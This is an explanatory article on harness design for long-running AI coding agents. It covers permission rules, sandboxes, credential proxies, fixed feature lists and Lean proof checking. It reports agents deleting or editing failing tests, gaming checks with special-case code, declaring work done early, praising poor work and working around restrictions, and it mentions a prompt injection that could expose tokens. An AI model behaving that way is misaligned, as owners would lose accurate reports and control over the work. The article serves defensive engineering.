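# Long-running AI agents with a fixed harness and externally checked progress

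## How long agent runs work and how they fail

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results so far. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, runs the commands in that text, returns the results, and starts or ends each stretch of work. Many engineers call it the scaffold. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) gives the shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness", which makes the harness everything in the agent except the model.

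A person can watch an agent do a ten-minute job. After an overnight job, they are left with changed files and a final message from the agent that may be wrong. Some designs address this by preventing the agent from changing the harness or the success criteria. They count progress only when an external check, such as a test result or a measured score, confirms it.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The harness sends the model the developer's request, some standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. This text is the model's only input. The model might reply with a call to read the file that computes order totals. It cannot open the file itself, so the harness does, and adds both the call and the file's contents to the record. The next turn starts from this longer text.

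A few turns later the model may request an edit and then a run of the test suite, a set of small programs that each run part of the shop's code and compare the result with an expected value. If a test fails, the failure message goes into the record and becomes part of the next observation. In most harnesses, unless someone has built in another check, the loop ends when the model replies with a closing message and no tool request, whether or not the work is done. Limits on time or spending can end it sooner.

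A long run can repeat this turn thousands of times. Some runs last more than a day. *Long-running Agents* (2026), an engineer's survey of the field, cites internal tests at Anthropic in which a 2025 model coded for over 30 hours. Clock time is a poor measure of difficulty, so the nonprofit evaluator METR uses the time horizon instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, often one half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now finish tasks of about a human work week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, though most of the human times are estimates. Figures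 from everyday work are much lower. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Both shares had at least doubled since March. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with projections from METR's chart at 80% reliability and found the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, when real work is messier.

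### Why one job takes several sessions

Every turn lengthens the record, but the model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This limit is called its context window. Even a million-token window fills up during a day's work, and performance degrades well before then, which *Long-running Agents* calls context rot. So the harness has to shorten the record or start a new one.

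A session here means one continuous stretch of work by the model. In compaction, the harness shortens the record by replacing its older part with a summary, and the same session continues. In a context reset, the harness clears the context window and starts a new session, in which the model reads a handoff file from the previous one.

The choice between compaction and resets can matter a good deal. An Anthropic engineer who built harnesses that produce whole applications found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as the context window filled. Compaction did not fix this, because the model was still continuing from a shortened history instead of starting fresh. Resets did, but they used extra tokens and time, and they worked only if the handoff file held enough for the next session to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the engineer dropped the resets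 and ran each build as one long session with compaction.

After a reset, the new session lacks anything that wasn't written down. The shop's folder contains a half-built discount feature, but not the reason the previous session abandoned a simpler design, or a record of which of today's failing tests were already failing yesterday. *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison to a project "staffed by engineers working in shifts", each of whom arrives with no memory of the last shift. Compaction causes a similar loss more gradually, as the harness summarises the original goal and then summarises the summary. The survey names this loss of detail as the most common reason an agent does something its owner never asked for.

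One remedy is to put a second loop around the first. The Ralph loop, popularised by Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson, is a short script that takes the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and the saved notes, and calls the agent. It then runs the tests, appends what happened to a progress file, updates the task list and repeats. Each pass can begin with an empty window because the plan and the notes are on disk. Hosted services add ways to recover from failures. Anthropic's service logs every model output, tool call and result outside the process that runs the loop, so a new process can pick up the job after a crash. None of this ensures that the notes are accurate, and in late 2025 Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* still described consistent progress across several windows as an open problem.

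### Frameworks, harnesses and what "fixed" means

Most people build a harness on a framework, a library of building blocks for agents such as Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK or Google's ADK. A framework supplies code for common jobs like running the loop or compacting the record. It becomes a harness only when someone decides which tools the model gets, what its instructions are, when a session ends and what happens next. The engineer at Anthropic built two different harnesses on the same SDK. One passed web designs back and forth for 5 to 15 rounds between a model that made them and a model that criticised them. The other added a planning model and built complete applications.

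Coding products such as Claude Code and Cursor have much of a harness built in. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* distinguishes this part from the outer harness, which users add for their own project. The outer harness includes instruction files and hooks. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set points, such as before the agent saves a change to the project's history.

A harness counts as fixed here if the agent cannot change it during the run. Its human owners may change it between runs, and they usually have reason to. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these go stale as models improve. The engineer who dropped the context resets was removing one such assumption. The same engineer read the logs of the model that judged the work, looked for verdicts a person would have disputed, and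 rewrote that model's instructions over several rounds. The harness was still fixed, because no agent could rewrite those instructions during a job to get a better verdict.

### Three things in one folder

An agent with permission to write files could change the work product, the harness or the success criteria. The work product is whatever the owner wants made, here the shop's code. The harness includes the loop script, the hooks and the standing instructions. The success criteria are the written or executable statement of what counts as finished or improved. An evaluator applies them, and it may be a test program, a measurement, another model or a person. The agent's job is to change the work product, and it has no comparable need to rewrite the loop script or lower the standard for success.

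An ordinary coding setup nevertheless puts all three in one editable folder. The shop's repository, the folder whose history the developers track, holds both the code that computes prices and the tests of that code. It usually also holds the agent's instruction file and the settings for the hooks. With a Ralph loop, the task list and progress notes often go there too. Programmers used this arrangement long before agents existed, so that a change in what the program does would arrive with the change to its test, and a colleague who copied the folder would get everything needed to build and check the program. The agent needs write access to the code, and the simplest way to grant it is to grant access to the whole folder.

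Human teams have other safeguards, because colleagues review each other's changes and every change carries a programmer's name. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* notes that a coding agent has no such social accountability. According to the guide, most people who give agents a lot of freedom let the agent write the tests. They then check that the tests pass and cover enough of the code, and do some manual testing. The same agent has therefore written both the work and most of the standard for judging it. The guide calls such tests "not good enough yet".

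### Four common failures

An agent may declare a job finished too early. The first session on the discount feature builds a box where customers can type a code. A later session finds the box and a set of passing tests and reports the feature complete, although no code subtracts anything from the price. A summary of Anthropic's 2025 post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists this failure and a related one in which the agent marks features complete without testing them end to end. The engineer at Anthropic saw something similar when a single agent, working without the larger harness, built a program for making video games. The editing screens looked plausible, but the characters in the game appeared without responding to the controls, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault lay.

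Agents also praise their own poor work. An agent asked to review a checkout page it has just built may commend the clear layout even though the discount box sits below the "pay" button. The engineer saw agents confidently praise work that a human observer would find obviously mediocre, especially in tasks like visual design, where no test can give a clear pass or fail. Using a separate model as the judge helped, but in early runs it was also too lenient. It identified real faults, then argued that they were minor and approved the work.

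A third failure is the regression, in which a change breaks something that worked before. Suppose the fifth session changes how the shop rounds prices so that discounts display neatly. The sales tax calculation depended on the old rounding, so the tax is now a cent off on some orders. Long runs are prone to regressions because the session that wrote the tax code has ended, and a later session may lack the information that the tax depends on the rounding. Regressions can also happen within a session. *Long-running Agents* gives the example of an agent that reintroduces a bug it fixed nine turns earlier. Running the whole test suite after every change will catch a regression if a test covers the part that broke.

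An agent can also get a test suite to pass by altering the tests instead of fixing the code. For example, a test may expect a 10% discount to reduce a $50 order to $45, while the program still charges $50. The agent can fix the calculation, change the expected price to $50, or delete the test, and the suite will pass in all three cases. *Long-running Agents* describes deleting failing tests as very common, and Anthropic's 2025 two-agent harness included an instruction forbidding it. The agent can still edit the test file despite such an instruction. Some edits to tests are legitimate, since if the shop's owner cancels the discount, the old test is wrong and should be changed.

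The edit is a fault because it replaces the work. Tampering means changing the evaluator, the criteria or the reported result instead of doing the work, so overwriting the record of a failed test is tampering as much as rewriting the test is. Gaming means satisfying an unaltered evaluator without achieving what its owners meant it to measure. In the shop, that could be code that charges $45 for any $50 order with a discount code, because the test covers that case, and charges full price for everything else. Write protection on the test file would prevent the edited test but not the special case, which is ordinary code in a file the agent is allowed to change.

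Many researchers call both kinds of behavior "reward hacking", and reward hacking can distort measurements of agents' capabilities. Before METR publishes a time horizon, it searches the agents' runs for reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review those flagged and decide whether to change the runs' scores.

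## Keeping the harness out of the agent's reach

The agent adding discount codes can write to the folder that holds the shop's hooks, instruction file and tests. Its owner could tell it to leave those files alone or, at the other extreme, run the harness on a different machine and give the agent no password it might misuse. The table ranks five methods from weakest to strongest, by how much has to go wrong before the agent can change what the method protects. A container is an isolated environment with its own files, and credentials are passwords or tokens that let a program act on someone's behalf.

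| Method | What enforces it | What it stops | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing outside the model | Edits that the model avoids once told | The agent, by ignoring it; the harness, by dropping it during compaction |
| Tool permissions and hooks | The harness, before it runs a tool call | Calls that match a rule or that a hook script rejects | The user, and the agent too if it can write to the settings |
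| Read-only files owned by another user | The operating system | Any write by the agent's programs, whichever tool or script attempts it | The files' owner or an administrator |
| Harness outside the agent's container | The boundary of the container | Changes to the loop or its log by code the agent runs | Whoever operates the harness |
| Credentials and data the agent never holds | Their absence from the agent's environment | Copying or direct use, even by an agent that controls its whole container | Whoever controls the place that stores them |

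The weaker methods are still needed alongside the stronger ones. Hiding the shop's GitHub token, for example, doesn't protect a test file in the workspace, the folder where the agent works. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex combine several methods.

### Instructions

An instruction is text in the model's input, and the harness doesn't check tool calls against it. Anthropic explains in its guide to Claude Code's permissions that instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the same reasoning to a database incident in which the agent could reach both the live data and the data needed for recovery. The possible damage depended on what the system could do, and a warning in the prompt didn't limit that.

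Instructions can also disappear during a long run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in place of a person. It considers limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but rereads them there at every check. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a limit stops applying if compaction removes the message that set it. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a rule that the harness enforces.

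*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that in most of the cases it describes, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Instructions are still easy to add and prevent some honest mistakes, and a few setups, such as the machine-learning experiment loop autoresearch, rely on them alone to protect their scoring code.

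### Permission rules and hooks

The model can only request a tool call, so the harness can refuse to run it. Claude Code has deny, ask and allow rules, and checks them in that order. A deny rule on a folder therefore overrides an allow rule on one file inside it. If a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code leaves that tool out of the model's input.

A hook can apply logic that a fixed rule can't express. Claude Code runs the hook's script before a tool call and passes it the details of the call. The script returns an exit code, the number a program gives when it finishes. According to Anthropic's hooks guide, an exit code of 2 blocks the call and sends the script's reason to the agent, while 0 doesn't block it. Any other number produces an error notice, and the call goes ahead. A guard script that crashes will often return one of those other numbers, so it needs to catch its own errors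 and return 2.

The same guide includes a script that blocks edits to sensitive files, including everything in `.git`, the folder that holds the project's version history. The script runs before the agent uses either of its two file-editing tools. But the agent can also change files with shell commands, the kind typed into a terminal, and those don't trigger the script. Anthropic suggests checking shell commands as well, or scanning the whole project folder for changes at the end of each turn.

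Permission rules have a similar gap because they compare text. A rule against a command matches the usual way of writing it, and Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against editing a file covers the editing tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly. In the shop, a deny rule on the test folder would block a direct edit to the test that expects $45, but a script the agent wrote to reformat every file in the repository could change the tests without triggering the rule.

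Users can undo their own rules and hooks. An organisation can prevent this with managed settings, which take precedence over user and project settings. The University of Vermont describes a managed deny rule in Claude Code as absolute, whereas users can widen what sandboxed commands may read. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a team or enterprise login, a mod, which is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

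### Read-only files and sandboxes

The operating system checks every attempt to open a file for writing, whichever program makes it. The reformatting script would fail on a read-only test file just as an editing tool would.

This protection depends on who owns the file. Codex runs by default with a real user's permissions, according to OpenAI's account of its Windows sandbox. Without further limits, an agent with those permissions can make read-only files that the user owns writable again. The files therefore need a different owner. Their folder does too, because on Linux and macOS a program that can write to a folder can usually replace the files in it.

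Claude Code's managed settings can keep the policy file in a system folder that ordinary users can't change. *Claude Code*, a practitioner's configuration guide, includes a script that copies the policy there with administrator rights. A link from the system folder to a copy in the repository would be easier to maintain, but any program running as the user, including the agent, could then rewrite the policy. Anthropic lets organisations use such links, and Claude Code shows a warning when one leads outside the system folder.

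A sandbox gives the same kind of protection without a second account. The harness has the operating system limit which files a command can read or write and which sites it can contact. These limits also apply to any program the command starts. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

### Settings inside the workspace

Coding products such as Claude Code read some of their settings from the project folder, where the agent can edit them like any other file unless they have special protection. The protective script in Anthropic's hooks guide would have this weakness without other safeguards, because both the script and the settings file that makes Claude Code run it are in the project's `.claude` folder.

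Some designs deliberately let agents revise parts of their harness. The danger is an unapproved change, which can do more than switch off a check. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, a command able to edit harness files could grant itself permissions or add a hook that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox.

The change may also outlast the run. Some owners run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container. Anthropic warns that if a session there can write to the configuration, it can leave hooks or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the owner starts the program. A single container protects the owner's machine from the agent, but it doesn't separate the harness from the agent.

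The same problem can arise less directly through programs that users exempt from Claude Code's sandbox because they don't work inside it. If an exempt program reads what to run from a file in the workspace, as Docker Compose does, an agent that can write the file can decide what runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises keeping exemptions narrow and gives an example in which the user approves each run of an exempt script.

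#### What Claude Code protects

Claude Code's permission system keeps a list of protected paths. It includes `.git`, `.claude`, editor settings and various files that make other tools run code automatically. When the agent tries to write to one, the result depends on the permission mode:

- In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user.
- In auto mode, the classifier decides.
- In `dontAsk` mode, which suits automated scripts, Claude Code refuses.
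- In `bypassPermissions` mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments, Claude Code allows the write.

Sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans usually start in Auto mode, although runs launched by a script start in Manual. For many users, then, protection of the harness settings depends on another model's judgment unless they add a stricter safeguard. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve writes to the harness settings in advance, but a prompt about `.claude` includes an option to let the agent edit its own settings for the rest of the session.

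The sandbox covers commands that are already running. It blocks writes to Claude Code's settings and hook scripts, and to the parts of `.git` that can make git run other programs. The rest of `.git` stays writable, so the agent can still commit its work. Allow rules can't exempt these paths. The only way to lift the block is to turn off file isolation altogether, which a project's own settings can't do. The block also makes an ordinary git merge fail if it needs to replace a protected file.

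Some defaults of Claude Code's sandbox are risky for an overnight run. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on, doesn't work on native Windows, and covers only shell commands. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it outside. According to Anthropic, owners can make Claude Code exit when the sandbox can't start, and can forbid retries outside the sandbox.

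#### What Codex protects

Codex uses its sandbox by default. In the standard setup described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can write to the workspace but has no network access. Within the workspace, `.git` is read-only, as are the `.codex` and `.agents` folders if they exist. If `.git` is only a pointer to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. Codex is stricter about `.git` than Claude Code is. Making a commit requires writing to the protected Git folder, so the agent needs approval to leave the sandbox before it can commit.

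Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do and when it must ask for approval. Turning off approval prompts for an overnight run leaves the sandbox in place, but choosing full access removes both the sandbox and the protection on folders. OpenAI's requirements file for its own staff permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes, which rules out full access.

Neither product's list of protected paths includes the project's tests, since changing them is a normal part of many jobs. An owner who wants them locked has to protect them explicitly. In Codex, a permission profile can make chosen paths read-only, as OpenAI's *Permissions* shows for a folder of development settings. In Claude Code, a deny rule can stop the editing tools from changing the test folder. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox's limits, so shell commands can't change the folder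 either and the reformatting script would fail.

### A harness outside the container

Anthropic originally built Managed Agents, the hosted service it described in April 2026, with the harness, the log and the agent's working files all in one container. When a container failed, the job was lost. Debugging was also difficult because, from outside, a bug in the harness looked the same as a lost network message or a dead container. The containers often held customers' data, so engineers couldn't simply inspect one.

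The redesign separates the harness, the sandbox and the session log. The sandbox is the container where the agent's commands run. The session log is an append-only record of every event, so programs can add entries but not change old ones. The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and receiving text.

If the sandbox crashes during a test run, the harness and the log survive, and the harness reports the crash to the model as a failed tool call. If the model retries, the harness can start a new container from a standard recipe. Edits that existed only on the old container's disk are presumably lost, so a long job still needs to push its work to a repository regularly.

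If the harness crashes, the log and the sandbox survive, and a new harness continues from the last event in the log. The design has no way to rebuild a lost log, so recovery depends on storing the log reliably.

The log also makes compaction less risky, because the harness can shorten what the model reads while the full history stays in storage. The model can go back to the events that led up to a particular action.

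Code in the sandbox only receives commands and returns text, so it can't change the loop. The agent could edit every file in its container without altering the limits on the run or the record of a failed test. It could still edit any tests that came with the shop's code, because those are in the container too. An owner who wants test results the agent can't influence has to keep a separate copy of the tests and run them outside the container.

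The separation also made the service faster, because a session no longer waits for a container it may never need. Anthropic found that the median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90%.

### Credentials and data the agent never holds

Code that an agent writes can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out. In the single-container version of Managed Agents, the environment included access tokens. To expose them, a prompt injection (text planted in a file or web page to give the agent new instructions) only had to get the agent to read its own environment. An attacker with the tokens could then start new sessions without the original restrictions. Narrower tokens would have helped, but Anthropic saw that they relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with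 them, so its engineers moved the tokens to where the sandbox couldn't reach them.

An agent can use a service without holding the credential for it. Managed Agents keeps the tokens for many outside tools in a vault. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which fetches the token and calls the tool, so neither the agent nor the harness ever has the token. For git, Managed Agents uses the repository's token while setting up the container, and the agent can then push and pull without handling the token.

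In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the real GitHub token and gives the agent a limited substitute. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy inspects each git request, for instance to confirm that a push goes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token.

In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available while the environment installs the software the project needs, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. On a developer's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox can give commands a placeholder instead of a password, and a proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved sites. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the owner has to name each one.

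Owners can withhold data in the same way. They keep held-out tests from the agent so that it can't edit them or write code to fit their expected values. Withholding a token doesn't improve the agent's work, though. The proxy will accept a broken discount feature if the agent pushes it to the right branch.

### Workflows that can resume

Owners can also take some decisions away from the agent. In a workflow, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls a model to do the work inside them. For the discount feature, the code might call a model to write a plan, let an agent edit the shop and then run the tests. If any test fails, the code sends the failure back to the agent; otherwise, it sends the change to a person for review. The agent can't skip the tests, because the code runs them regardless of what the agent writes in its closing message.

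Temporal and LangGraph are two frameworks for building such workflows. In Temporal, the developer writes the order of the steps as a program. Anything with an unpredictable result, including a call to a model, goes into a separate function called an activity, and Temporal saves the result of each activity that finishes. If the machine crashes after the agent's edits but before the tests, another machine reruns the program from the top, using the saved results of finished activities until it reaches the tests. For this to work, the program must be deterministic, meaning it takes the same path whenever it gets the same results.

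LangGraph represents a job as a graph. Each node is a function that may call a model, and the edges determine which node runs next. An edge can follow a fixed rule, such as returning to the editing node if any test failed, or it can depend on the model's answer, which lets the model choose the next step. The developer can also add a checkpointer, which saves the job's state after each step so that an interrupted run can resume from there. A node that was interrupted partway through restarts from the beginning.

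As long as the saved state survives and the agent can't edit the workflow's code, the steps run in the order the developer wrote, and a crash doesn't erase the finished ones. But a step can still run more than once. Suppose a step emails customers about the new discount codes, and the machine crashes after the emails go out but before it records that they were sent. The saved state shows the step as unfinished, so the framework runs it again and customers get a second email.

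Jarmak describes a way to handle this gap. Before acting, the program saves what it is about to do and an ID for the operation. If it crashes, its replacement finds that record and retries with the same ID. The email service then has to recognise the ID and return the earlier result, or reach the same end state without repeating the effect. If it can do neither, someone has to work out what happened.

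A program that seems to have crashed may only be slow, and it may keep running after its replacement has started. Jarmak recommends giving each period of ownership its own number. The system that receives a change checks this number first and rejects late changes from the old program. Changes with the current number still have to pass the normal checks.

Resuming correctly also doesn't make the model's output correct. A framework saves a wrong plan as reliably as a right one, and after a crash it passes the same wrong plan to the next step. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check.

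In Jarmak's scheme, an agent's report can therefore move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready". Completing the work requires evidence from outside the agent. The workflow's code also has to act on that evidence. If a reviewer can reject the discount feature but the code can still publish it, the rejection has no effect.

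## Fixing the definition of done before work starts

A workflow can block a broken discount feature only if someone has written down what a working one does. If the agent writes that description at the end of the job, it can fit the description to whatever it has built. Some designs for long runs therefore put the success criteria in a file before any coding starts.

Anthropic's two-agent harness of November 2025 is a simple example. Anthropic's engineers had found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many sessions, couldn't build a production-quality web application from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Anthropic's chat site. According to Anthropic, the model often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the application to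 run again.

### Anthropic's feature list

The harness first runs an initializer agent, which prepares the project for later sessions. It expands the user's request into a list of features and writes a start-up script, `init.sh`, that launches the application on a development server. It also creates a progress file and makes the first git commit. Every later session runs a coding agent. Anthropic gives both agents the same system prompt, tools and harness, and changes only the first user prompt.

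For the copy of claude.ai, the initializer listed over 200 features. Each entry has a description, the steps for testing it and a field called `passes`, which starts as false. An entry for the shop's discount codes in the same format might look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "A valid code takes 10% off an order",
  "steps": [
    "Put $50 of goods in the basket",
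    "Enter a valid discount code",
    "Check that the total is $45",
    "Reload the page and check the total again"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The list addresses two of the failures described earlier. An agent that sees a convincing checkout page also sees which features still have `passes` set to false, so it has less reason to declare the job finished. The list also divides the job into small units, and the prompt tells the agent to take one feature at a time.

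At the start of a coding session, the agent confirms which folder it is in, reads the git history, the progress file and the feature list, and picks the most important unfinished feature. Before building anything, it starts the server and runs a basic test of the whole application. For the chat site, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If the previous session left the application broken, the agent repairs it first. After building and testing the feature, it changes the flag, commits the code and adds a summary to the progress file.

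Without specific instructions on testing, Claude would run unit tests or send requests straight to the server, and it sometimes missed that a feature didn't work for someone using the site. So the engineers gave it Puppeteer, a tool that controls a web browser, and told it to test each feature as a human user would. Anthropic describes the improvement as dramatic, though the post gives no success rates with and without the browser. Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

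#### Why the list is in JSON

The engineers tried different formats and settled on JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, because they found the model was less likely to inappropriately change a JSON file than a Markdown one. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. JSON does make them easy to detect, since a program can compare two versions field by field.

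The coding agent may change only the `passes` field. Its prompt includes a strongly worded instruction that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, because this could lead to missing or faulty features. But an instruction is the weakest protection in the previous section's table. The agent can still write to the file, so it could delete the discount entry or remove the step that reloads the page.

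The agent also sets the flag itself. In the same session, it builds the discount feature, decides whether it has tested the feature properly and writes `"passes": true`. The list makes that claim more specific than a closing message would, and a person can check it by repeating the steps, but until someone does, the flag is still the agent's own account of its work.

### Letting the evaluator set the flag

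A stronger version keeps the official list outside the agent's container and lets only the evaluator update it. Each feature also needs a check that a program can run. The harness gives every session a copy of the list, and after the session it runs this loop's remaining steps itself:

```text
approved = owner's feature list, with every "passes" set to false

while any feature has passes = false and budget remains:
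    target = first feature with passes = false
    commit = run_session(target, copy of approved)

    if commit.feature_list != approved:
        log the difference and drop the commit
        continue

    for each feature in approved:
        feature.passes = evaluator.run(feature.check, commit)
```

The agent no longer has any reason to edit the file, because the harness would reject even a change from false to true. The checks are stored with the approved list, so the agent can't change those either. If the discount appears to work, the agent commits the code and the evaluator tests it.

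The last two lines run every check, including those for features that passed earlier. If a change to rounding breaks the sales tax calculation, the tax feature's flag goes back to false and a later session works on the feature again. In Anthropic's version, that flag would stay true until an agent noticed the regression. But running 200 browser checks after each session takes time. An owner could run the full set less often, but some flags would then reflect an older version of the code.

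Writing the checks is also more work than writing the steps. "Check that the total is $45" is easy to turn into a browser script. But in one of Anthropic's steps, the agent has to check that the chat area shows its "welcome state". To script that check, someone would have to specify what the welcome state includes or let another model judge a screenshot.

Dropping the whole commit may throw away good code because of one stray edit. The harness could instead restore the protected text and keep the rest. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, did this for the fixed parts of their agent's instruction file. In each run, Claude Opus 5 had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes to improve problem-solving programs, and they did ten runs for each set of instructions. Before each session, their loop returned the workspace to the last commit and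 restored the original wording of the fixed instructions.

The agent in that experiment could run a scorer on the development data but was instructed not to alter the scoring. After each run, Liang and colleagues used a separate scorer to test every saved program on data that had never been in the workspace. An agent that altered the development scorer would have misled its own later sessions, but it couldn't have changed the reported result that way.

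Restoring the list or rejecting edits to it does not stop an agent from gaming the checks. The discount check tests only one amount, so code written just for a $50 order would still pass.

### Formal proof as the strictest case

A mathematical theorem can cover every case at once. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps that a program can check against the rules of logic. Among mathematicians, the most popular system for this is Lean, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains. Here is a small theorem without its proof:

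```lean
theorem sum_order (m n : Nat) : m + n = n + m := by sorry
```

The text before `:=` states that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same result. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof, and an agent's job is to replace it with a proof. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, accepts the proof only if it has no gaps, however convincing the agent's explanation is.

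The statement serves as the feature list, and a person can fix it before the agent starts. With the statement fixed, people also don't have to read the agent's output, which may be enormous. In a project Anthropic announced in September 2026, AI took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Hales says the earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took around 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work.

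The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far people can now rely on this arrangement. The hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof made with Claude. Maier writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it came with a four-page note and no paper, so mathematicians had no conventional proof to read. By the next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified the proof as correct.

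### What else has to stay fixed

A theorem's meaning depends on its definitions as well as its wording. The line about `m + n` relies on the definitions of natural numbers, addition and equality. If an agent could redefine addition, it could prove something else without changing the line. A trusted statement therefore has to include every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly.

In a May 2025 message on Lean's public chat, Rute (2025) proposed a tool to check that the theorem an untrusted agent proves is the same as the reference theorem another party wrote. Lean now comes with a program called comparator that does this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

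Comparator takes two files. The challenge, which a trusted person writes, contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solution comes from the agent. The tool then works in roughly this order, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software:

1. It builds the challenge and the solution inside a sandbox and exports both as data.
2. It compares every definition and other declaration that the statement uses, and rejects the solution if any of them differ.
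3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms its owner allows.
4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel.

The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can run programs while Lean builds it. After exporting the proof, comparator checks it outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't interfere.

Other tools make similar comparisons. The *verify proof* tool in AXLE, a proof-checking service from the company Axiom, also compares definitions. If the trusted file defines a number as 5, the submission must give it the same value. SafeVerify compares files that Lean has already built. It doesn't protect against code that runs during the build, so its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, suggests building in a sandbox first.

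#### Axioms and settings

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an agent free to add axioms could assume the theorem it was meant to prove. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms, and the owner can permit those and reject all others. Lean treats `sorry`, which marks a missing proof, as an axiom. A gap anywhere in the supporting code will therefore appear in the list of axioms the theorem depends on. The list also shows when a proof trusts the result of compiled code instead of having the kernel check the calculation.

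The owner also has to fix the checker's settings in advance. AXLE lets a user list supporting theorems that may remain unproved, which is useful when a project is half finished. A later version of the service stopped checking the proofs of those theorems to save time, and AXLE warns that errors and forbidden axioms inside them no longer cause a failure. An agent that could add theorems to the list could exempt the hard part of its job from checking.

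Even the version of Lean can affect whether a proof passes. The website Artificial Wasteland tested the 26 Lean files behind its pages on a new release. Two no longer compiled, and Lean reported that eight theorems depended on an additional axiom, although nobody had edited the files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* traces the extra axiom in one short example to a change in Lean's core library. The axiom was one of the three standard ones and did no harm, but if an owner had forbidden it, an unchanged proof would have started to fail the check.

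Checkers can also have bugs. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false statement through, and there may be others. Comparator can therefore run the proof through several independently written kernels, so a bug lets a false proof pass only if it affects all of them. The owner still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator itself.

#### Checking the Riemann proof

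All of these precautions were used in November. Sutherland (2026) published results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the five main theorems used only the standard axioms. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. Without this check, readers could have worried that an altered definition of the zeta function had made the problem easier. Two independently written kernels accepted the full proof that day.

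Dozens of people then compiled the code for themselves. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) records that volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. The volunteers wrote this file after the proof had appeared, but it used a definition already in Mathlib that experts had examined, so the statement didn't have to come from the person whose work they were checking.

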